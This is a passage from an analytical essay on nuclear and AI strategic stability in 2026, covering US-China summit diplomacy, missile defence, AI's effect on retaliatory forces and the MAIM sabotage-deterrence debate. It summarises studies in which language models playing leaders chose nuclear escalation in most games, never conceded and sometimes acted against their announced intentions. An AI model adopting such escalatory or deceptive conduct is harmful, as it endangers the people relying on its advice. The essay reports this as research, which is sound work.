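| Main achievement | New boards for trade and investment | The formula itself |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue |
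| American and Chinese nuclear forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row is the most surprising, because the two governments were explaining an agreement on strategic stability. Trump separately told reporters on the flight home that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and had received a very positive response, but he would not say that anyone had committed to anything. Wang did not mention the conversation.

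Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could show voters aircraft orders and farm sales, while Xi could show that an American president had apparently accepted a Chinese framework for the relationship. Liu thinks the two boards may be the most lasting practical result, because they give officials somewhere to take trade disputes before they become crises. As described, though, the boards would not cover the hardest subjects, including Taiwan and military technology.

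In the SALT I talks, the Americans announced their own definition of a heavy missile and the Soviets did not agree to it. Wang likewise gave only his own side's definition when he introduced his explanation with the words "This is how China understands it". Washington now knows the Chinese meaning but neither accepted nor rejected it in its own account, so Beijing can only guess whether Washington accepts it.

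American statements about Taiwan made the formula harder to interpret. Wang said he had the impression that Washington did not accept Taiwan moving towards independence. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, insisted that American policy had not changed. But Trump told Fox News that he was holding back an arms sale to Taiwan, worth $12 billion to $14 billion, and that its approval depended on China. He called it "a very good negotiating chip". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from Trump's remarks, but not from Rubio's, that the formula included American restraint over Taiwan.

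The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* was more hopeful. It warned against overreacting to the phrase, but found it promising that both governments had agreed to it at all. That is a reasonable judgment of the political mood, but agreeing on a phrase does not show either government how the other sees the nuclear balance.

### Golden Dome

Five days after Trump left Beijing, Xi received Putin there. In a joint statement, they condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield with interceptors on the ground and in space, as a threat to global strategic stability. They also called Washington irresponsible for letting New START expire, according to *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (Lee and Wang, 2026).

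China and Russia had made the argument in more detail in May 2025, in their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They objected to a shield "not subject to any constraints" that would defend against missiles of every kind, including those of equally powerful opponents (reported in Air University, 2025). Earlier American defences had officially been meant to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea. According to *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025), they also accused Washington of deliberately seeking a first-strike capability, and argued that this put almost insurmountable obstacles in the way of nuclear arms control.

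This is strategic stability in the narrow sense, and Andropov reasoned the same way when he attacked Reagan's missile defence plan. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* describes a further Chinese worry, that the programme would include ways of disabling missiles before launch.

The same shield would threaten China much more than Russia. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of a country's warheads and the shield then stops 50 of those fired in return. A country that began with 1,500 warheads would have 150 left and get 100 through, while one that began with 600 would have 60 left and get only ten through. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic about a shield that the United States has not yet built. But they show why Beijing might respond by building more warheads, which American planners would then have to consider when deciding how large a shield to build.

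The 2025 joint statement was also selective in its criticism. Air University points out that it left out China's and Russia's own space-based systems. And a missile shield can be worth having even if it alarms rivals, since it might protect millions of people from an accidental launch or a small attack. That argument for Golden Dome would be more persuasive if Washington accepted a limit on its size, as it did for earlier missile defences in the ABM Treaty.

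Within a week, Xi had used "strategic stability" with Trump to describe the whole relationship between two countries, and with Putin to describe a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. The two uses need not conflict, because a country that feels secure against a first strike may find good relations easier. But the threat that China condemned on 20 May appears in neither the American nor the Chinese account of what Trump and Xi agreed on 14 and 15 May.

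### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first summit of its kind. In their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security" but defined neither term. The White House reported the same commitment, according to RT's *Белый дом* (2026).

Only the last of the declaration's four points concerns nuclear weapons. In its two sentences, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

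They set no limit on any weapon and no date for the dialogue. They did not mention New START, Golden Dome, Taiwan or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, told Reuters that the sentence on nuclear war was positive but that "We need much more than rhetoric." Wang Yi was more enthusiastic, saying that the leaders had exchanged their strategic intentions in person and that officials would keep coordinating. Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought Putin had gained credibility from it, while Trump had gained only a photograph.

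The sentence about nuclear war is a poor guide to what will follow it. Croucher traces it to Reagan and Gorbachev, who first issued it in Geneva in 1985 and agreed two years later on a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint at using nuclear weapons.

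The day after the Shenzhen summit, Ryabkov, a senior Russian diplomat, said he saw no grounds to expect formal arms talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, though the meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. He also thought it rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing, as Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) reports. Kimball wanted the declaration to lead to disarmament, but Ryabkov's remarks made clear that Moscow would first want to discuss many other issues.

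### Whether a shared phrase amounts to recognition

Neither the May formula nor the November declaration describes a military balance, so neither can amount to mutual recognition of one. Neither indicates how many weapons each country has, whether it could still retaliate after an attack, or what it would consider a threat to that ability.

Beijing and Moscow also give "recognition" a different meaning. In the Chinese text of their 2025 statement, published by Huanqiu, they call on nuclear powers to settle disputes by recognising and respecting each other's security interests and concerns. They want to remove the causes of conflict first, and describe arms control as only one part of that effort. A government can accept every American figure about missiles without recognising American interests in Taiwan, or recognise those interests while disputing the figures. Kissinger's idea of legitimacy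 included both kinds of recognition, and he would probably have taken the Chinese demand seriously. But the Chinese approach puts the harder task first; the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 while they still disagreed about much of the world.

An ambiguous phrase may still be useful. It gave Trump and Xi each something to show at home, and it gave their officials a reason to keep meeting. The United States and the Soviet Union also benefited from ambiguity about the purpose of their treaties, but those treaties contained numbers that each side could check. The 2026 agreement is ambiguous throughout and contains no such numbers.

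The greatest danger is that one side will rely on a promise the other does not think it made. Beijing could react to a large American arms sale to Taiwan as Moscow did to Reagan's missile defence programme. The Americans would see an ordinary sale under an unchanged policy, but Chinese leaders could see a breach of the stability that two presidents had agreed on, and therefore evidence about American intentions in general.

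The formula is therefore best described as usefully ambiguous, though it could lead to a dispute over Taiwan. It has probably had little effect on the nuclear balance. Before the summit, China was already building up its arsenal and the United States was already planning its shield, and neither government promised to change course.

### Why three powers are harder to balance

Suppose that the United States, Russia and China each insist on having as many warheads as the other two combined. If A, R and C stand for their arsenals, then

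A ≥ R + C, R ≥ A + C and C ≥ A + R.

Adding the three conditions gives A + R + C ≥ 2(A + R + C). No positive numbers can satisfy this, because a positive total can't be at least twice itself.

As a rough illustration, if the United States and Russia had 1,500 warheads each and China had 600, the United States would go to 2,100 to match the other two combined. Russia would then face 2,100 American and 600 Chinese warheads, so it would go to 2,700. The United States would then need 3,300. Once it had them, the American and Russian arsenals would total 6,000 warheads, up from 3,000, with no increase in China's.

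The race can happen even if only the United States insists on matching the other two combined. Russia and China describe each other as partners, so Russia may want only to equal the United States. In that case, Washington goes to 2,100 warheads, Russia follows to 2,100, Washington goes to 2,700, and so on. These two demands make a settlement impossible, because the United States can match Russia and China combined (A ≥ R + C) while Russia matches the United States (R ≥ A) only if China has no warheads.

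American planners have some reason to add the Russian and Chinese arsenals together. Amber Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability* reports that Xi and Putin agreed at their May 2026 summit to stay in touch on nuclear arms control. Coordinated diplomacy is far short of a joint nuclear attack, but a cautious planner in Washington will find it hard to prove that the two countries would never fight together. Equally cautious planners in Moscow or Beijing will see the American response but not the doubt that caused it.

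Deterrence, however, does not require matching, as long as enough warheads survive to retaliate. Suppose again that 100 surviving warheads are enough, that each missile carries one warhead and sits in a silo, and that each incoming warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If Russia and China fired all 2,100 of their warheads at 1,500 American silos, about 324 American missiles would survive, so the United States could deter both rivals without building more weapons. China, with 600 silos, would keep only about 35 missiles after an attack by one rival with 1,500 warheads, and one or two after an attack by both.

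China could solve this problem by building many more silos, which would alarm Washington, or by making part of its force hard to find. If 150 of its 600 warheads were on submarines that nobody could locate, they would survive however many warheads its rivals had. The other two countries might then feel less need to respond, as long as they believed the submarines were only for retaliation.

A third power can also make an attack less attractive. If the United States used 1,200 of its 1,500 warheads to hit each Chinese silo twice, it would have 300 left to face Russia's 1,500. An attacker would have to be confident that the third power would stay out of the war and not exploit the attacker's weakness afterwards.

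Three governments would still find it harder than two to recognise a balance, because each would have to understand how the other two saw the balance and each other. A ceiling that reassured Moscow about Washington might seem to Beijing to let both stay far ahead of China. Inspections would also reveal a larger share of China's force than of America's or Russia's, as Weisiger's point about small arsenals implies.

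The naval powers of 1922 agreed on unequal numbers because the American promise about Pacific bases compensated Japan for its smaller fleet. China might likewise accept a smaller arsenal in return for something it valued, such as a limit on Golden Dome or on American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington might consider either concession too great. Japan also came to resent its ratio and left the naval treaties in the 1930s. But such a bargain would at least be arithmetically possible, because none of the three powers would have to match the other two combined.

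## How AI affects confidence in nuclear retaliation

Submarines that rivals cannot find reassure a government only while it believes they are hidden. AI may help a rival find, intercept or cut off weapons that would otherwise have survived to retaliate. It may also lead a government to worry about weapons that are still safe, or to rely on weapons that have become vulnerable.

Beliefs about nuclear forces were also sometimes wrong during the Cold War. Soviet missile submarines may have been far more exposed than most scholars supposed, and McNamara hedged against Soviet interceptors that never existed. AI makes states more likely to underestimate or overestimate a rival's capabilities, because software improvements are hard to observe. A new missile needs a factory, flight tests and a launcher, and satellites can photograph much of that. A navy that rewrites the program interpreting its sonar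 may detect submarines from much farther away, but its ships look the same.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sets out the cases for and against the claim that AI will expose nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). On land, drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine the drones' images with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose 2017 article Horowitz cites on this point, expect new technology to make attacks on nuclear forces more effective.

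Horowitz answers that a launcher's position is of little use unless the attacker can hit it before it moves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a launcher drives at 40 km/h, a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need another 30 minutes to identify the launcher and pass on its position, it could be anywhere within 40 km, an area about 178 times what one warhead can destroy. Software that cuts the analysts' time to one minute reduces the area to about 47 times what one warhead can destroy, which would still require far too many warheads for one launcher. If the attacker also has a weapon close enough to arrive in five minutes, the ratio drops to about two. AI therefore threatens mobile missiles most when the attacker has fast weapons nearby, or weapons that can change course in flight.

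The attacker also has to find all the launchers at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all of them is 36% for a force of 20 and less than 1% for a force of 100. The owner can lower these chances with decoys, tunnels and jamming, and would surely try to in a crisis.

A rival could place sensors in narrow waters that submarines must cross, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, has tried to train algorithms to track objects at sea better than people can. But detecting a submarine as it leaves port does not reveal where it is later. At 10 km/h, it could be up to 2,400 km away after ten days. Following it would take quiet underwater drones with a lot of battery power, and they would have to send data through water, which carries signals badly. Horowitz thinks tracking even British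 and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrows, would take an impractical number of sensors with present technology.

He acknowledges that these risks would grow if AI and the related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Expert forecasts offer little reassurance. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers on average predicted that an algorithm able to do mathematical research itself was about 45 years away, a forecast that has already proved far too slow. But hunting submarines also depends on batteries and underwater communications, which may not improve as quickly as software.

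### Missile defence and command systems

AI could make a missile defence more effective without adding interceptors. Suppose 60 of a country's warheads survive an attack, and it fires them along with 240 decoys. Its rival has 100 interceptors, each of which destroys its target. If the rival can't tell warheads from decoys, it stops about 20 warheads and about 40 get through. If AI helps it identify every warhead, it stops all 60.

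The retaliating country can respond by making decoys look more like warheads, disguising warheads as decoys, or building more weapons. It would need 140 surviving warheads, instead of 60, to get 40 past a perfect version of this defence. The ABM Treaty gave warning of a breakout by limiting large radars, which satellites could detect, but satellites could not have detected an improvement in the radars' software.

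Neither side would know how well the defence could tell warheads from decoys, because the defender has probably never seen its rival's best decoys in flight. This uncertainty, like doubt about hidden missiles, should discourage a first strike but encourage an arms build-up.

An attacker could also prevent retaliation by blocking the order to retaliate. Getting that order through is one of the hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in computer networks, but outsiders cannot judge what it could do against nuclear command systems, because their designs are secret. The attacker would have trouble judging too, since it can't rehearse the attack without risking discovery. The defender can keep backup channels and isolate the most important equipment, but cannot prove that no intruder has got in.

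Some modernisation plans make nuclear command systems harder to isolate. The Pentagon wants to link sensors and commanders across its forces and use AI to interpret the data. Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that the strategy for this network includes integrating nuclear command and communications. Horowitz warns that when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, even a conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk. An attacker might disable a network to blind an air force, and the victim might conclude that the real target was its ability to retaliate.

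The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation, in response to this fear. Historians dispute how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order. Such a system makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but it also increases the danger from a false alarm.

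### Warning and the time to decide

In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko falsely showed American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Oko did not use machine learning, but any automated warning system would present its operators with the same problem of deciding whether to believe an alarm.

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99% of alarms are false. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, only about 9% are false. An officer therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the warning data, and a government that misjudges its rival's intentions will misread a warning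 even when the system works perfectly.

AI might reduce false alarms by recognising missile launches more accurately. But engineers have no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulated ones and could not be sure how often it would fail in reality. An enemy might also tamper with the training data or feed the system false signals.

People may trust an AI system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz describes, people monitoring a task did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. Better training should help, and so should requiring confirmation from a separate kind of sensor.

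Faster analysis can also make a crisis safer. If missiles would land in 15 minutes and analysts need six minutes to confirm the warning, a leader has nine minutes to decide. Software that confirms it in two minutes gives the leader four more. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders decide more deliberately and reduce the pressure to launch on a false warning.

Conventional fighting could take that time away again. Militaries want AI partly to act before an opponent can react. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours might decide to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to fire them. Horowitz rightly replies that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat, but a plan written for a war lasting weeks may not suit one lasting hours.

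### Whether secure forces discourage dangerous automation

Horowitz expects a state confident of its second-strike capability to leave unreliable AI out of its nuclear forces, because it would gain little from using it. But a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept a less reliable system to gain speed or endurance.

The United States and Russia seem to fit this pattern. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said that he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions, and the United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, although experts have disputed how far its development has progressed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation.

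Horowitz also offers another explanation that would fit the Russian case, which is that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. There are still too few cases to tell which motive matters more, and he calls the influence of second-strike confidence an empirical question.

Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, trust it too little after it disappoints them, and eventually judge it about right. The danger is greatest in the early period, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before engineers have made it reliable. Too little trust can also be dangerous, because a military might reject a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

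Those who expect AI to weaken mutual vulnerability worry about more than bad automation. James Johnson, in a 2023 book that Payne summarises, argued that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signals on which stability depends. Lieber and Press worry about the weapons themselves. Horowitz is more persuasive about present technology, especially at sea, but his argument does not show that mutual vulnerability is safe, because it starts from a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, which a rival's AI may reduce.

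The two effects can reinforce each other. If Washington improves its tracking of mobile missiles, Beijing may become less confident that its missiles would survive an attack and automate its warning system to compensate. The automation raises the chance of a mistaken launch, which gives Washington more reason to want to destroy Chinese missiles early in a war. This could happen even if the tracking did not work, as long as Beijing believed it did.

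### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Governments may also use AI to advise the people who make nuclear decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models handle a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. By December 2026, the companies had superseded these with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4.

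Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that took it learned that this was an accident. Twelve games had an announced deadline.

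| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed off after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but crossed the tactical threshold in every game with one. It reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Gemini chose all-out war once.

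Some of the models' reasoning closely followed Schelling's. In a scenario built around fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and chose to de-escalate. The models' training data probably included a great deal of strategic theory, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that the theory is right.

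The game's rules explain part of the violence. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore usually meant losing territory, while a nuclear strike killed no real people. A deadline also gave a losing side little reason to hold back, much as a government that expects to decline has little to gain from peace in the crisis game. Payne acknowledges that there were only 21 games and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so even GPT-5.2's change of behaviour might have had a cause other than the deadline.

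A later test gave a much milder result. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models answered single questions, with no territory to win or opponent to beat. The contrast with Payne's games suggests that a model's advice depends heavily on how the problem is posed.

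When Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. The share of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a separate 2026 study, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

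The games show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another, so a government that knew exactly which model its rival consulted would still struggle to predict the model's advice. The rival might struggle too. The games do not show what a president would do, and Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### Promises to keep humans in control

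In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have made some commitment of this kind.

Trump and Xi may have gone further two years later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said humans "should always be involved" (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The three-power Shenzhen declaration does not contain it either. Neither side has explained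 how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two countries could discuss it at the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed in September to hold (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Bessent's version covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement but may require less of the humans. A president with four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would count as involved. In most accounts of Perimeter, an automatic system would have given local commanders the authority to launch, and they would count as involved too. Two governments could keep this promise with very different arrangements, and each might think the other had broken it.

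Neither side could easily check how much the other's commanders rely on algorithms. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, such as the neutron readings that distinguished banned from permitted missiles under the INF Treaty. No comparable instrument exists for measuring this reliance. Inspectors could watch an officer press a button in an exercise, but a software change could let the system fire without the officer the next day.

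A promise that nobody can check may still be believable if the government has its own reasons to keep it. Most leaders want to control their nuclear weapons, and militaries want weapons that work, but a promise from such a government adds little to what a rival could already guess. A rival would learn more from a promise by a government that fears a disarming strike, but as Horowitz notes, that government has more reason to refuse to make one. It may even want its enemies to think that retaliation is automatic. Payne cites recent experiments suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them.

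The promise can still influence people in government. An official who opposes automatic launch can cite the president's public commitment, and a diplomat can ask the other side what it means by "involved". If both governments gave the same answer, each would know more about how the other meant to decide, even though it could not inspect the software.

Horowitz proposes going further with an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the superpowers used to reduce misunderstandings between their navies. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deployed and tell each other when one had malfunctioned. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. But a government that explained how its warning system worked might help a rival deceive it, or reveal which officers an attacker would need to kill to prevent retaliation.

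## Whether rivals could recognise a balance in AI power

AI could unsettle two rivals even if it never affected their nuclear forces. If one country's AI became much better than the other's at research, hacking and weapons design, the weaker country might fear that lead as it would fear a lead in missiles. Recognising a balance in AI might calm the fear, but the two governments would first have to agree on what to count. British and American naval officers struggled for years to agree on how to compare their cruisers, even though anyone could see the ships in harbour.

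### What would be counted

In late 2026, estimates of how far China was behind the United States in AI ran from a few months to many years. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) had found a larger gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, which it reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

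The gap in computing capacity looks much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. AsiaOne reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips.

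| Measure | China's position | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | About three months behind | Models that a developer has not released |
| Cybersecurity | Six to seven months behind (open-weight models generally) | Closed Chinese models and all other abilities |
| One of China's largest data centres against the world's largest | About 7% | Every other data centre |
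| Chips | "Many years behind" | What engineers can do with weaker or rented chips |

These could all be right, because they measure different things. An American official who wants to keep restricting chip exports can point to the hardware, and a Chinese official who wants China treated as an equal can point to the models.

Even a count of chips would need a counting rule. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. A rented chip in a third country might count towards China's total, because a Chinese company uses it, or towards America's, because Washington may be able to cut off access.

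Counting chips also reveals little about how well engineers use them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 it released R1, a model developed with much less money and hardware than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised. If two countries agreed to equal computing capacity and one then found a way to train the same model with half the computation, it would in effect have doubled its allowance without adding chips.

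AI progress may also differ so much between fields that a single total would be meaningless. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance unevenly across sectors. A country might then be ahead in hacking but behind in biology. To combine the two fields into one total, the two governments would have to agree on how much a lead in one was worth in the other, and the naval yardstick failed because of the same problem.

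### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that could work without a common measure of AI power. Each state would only need to judge whether a rival was trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and be able to disable the attempt. The argument has five premises.

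1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could overpower all the others. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger.
2. No rival could rely on that state's promise to use the AI peacefully.
3. Rivals would see the attempt coming, because their intelligence services already watch each other's AI programmes.
4. They could disrupt it, because advanced AI depends on large data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with weak security.
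5. A government that expects its rivals to disrupt such an attempt will not make one.

Disruption could range from covert interference to open military attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that the states involved need to recognise it collectively. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that governments discuss which activities would provoke them, make known how their responses would escalate, and eventually accept inspections.

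In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead, and gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, and raising each to 80% would double the result to 51%.

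Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, concerns the fifth premise. They argued that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave up or was attacked, so it might as well race. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and giving up is worth 0. If an attack would leave the racing state no worse off than giving up, racing always makes sense. If the attack does a further 25 of damage, racing makes sense until the chance of being stopped exceeds 80%. But if the rival would stop too, and mutual restraint is worth 40, that threshold falls to 48%. A threat combined with a reciprocal deal therefore deters much better than a threat alone.

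Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it means giving up the claim that the threat would keep such a state from racing.

### A first strike as the source of stability

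MAIM works in almost the opposite way to mutual assured destruction, the superpowers' mutual vulnerability, despite the similar name. Nuclear stability comes from weapons that an attacker cannot destroy, while stability under MAIM comes from AI projects that an attacker can destroy. Mazarr objects that this "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They compare it instead with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

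Putting missiles in stronger silos usually makes a nuclear crisis safer, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want laboratories to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep watching and would not have to resort to missiles. But leaving laboratories easy for foreign governments to enter would probably make it easier for criminals to get in too.

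The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is a promising way to slow both sides, but that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack. MAIM may therefore be safest while security is poor, but no government is likely to accept poor security for long.

### What rivals could see

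Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers is that governments cannot observe AI progress well enough to know when to intervene. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. A breakthrough may also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Research takes place at many laboratories, some with several sites. A spy who learns enough to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence may also have learned enough to help their own country build it.

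American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design and learn of it only when China was far ahead. A country trying to avoid sabotage would also have a reason to understate its progress, so a modest public claim would not reassure its rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They are right that the motive for sabotage would exist without it. But a government that has announced it will disable threatening projects is under more pressure to act on weak evidence, because letting a suspicious project continue will make its later threats less credible.

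### Where the line would be

A red line for AI, meaning a point beyond which a rival would act, is much harder to find than one for nuclear weapons, where everyone can tell whether a weapon has exploded. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people rather than only assisting them. But a laboratory might let AI do 60% of its research one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after, and no particular day would mark the change. Delaney warns that a country could deliberately advance in steps too small to provoke a response.

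Recursion might also come too late to serve as a warning. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin.

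They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that this uncertainty restrains it. Both are good examples of deterrence through ambiguity, but they involve acts that both sides can observe. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has crossed its border, but it may not know how much of a rival's research is being done by AI.

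If all other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first, milder acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Elsewhere they argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage could make racing less worthwhile, but the victim could hardly learn from it whose line it had crossed, or even that there was a line, since a failed training run might look like a fault.

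### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

A nuclear balance can stabilise because each side needs only the ability to retaliate strongly enough to deter the other, however many warheads the other has. Having more warheads also does not make the next one faster to build.

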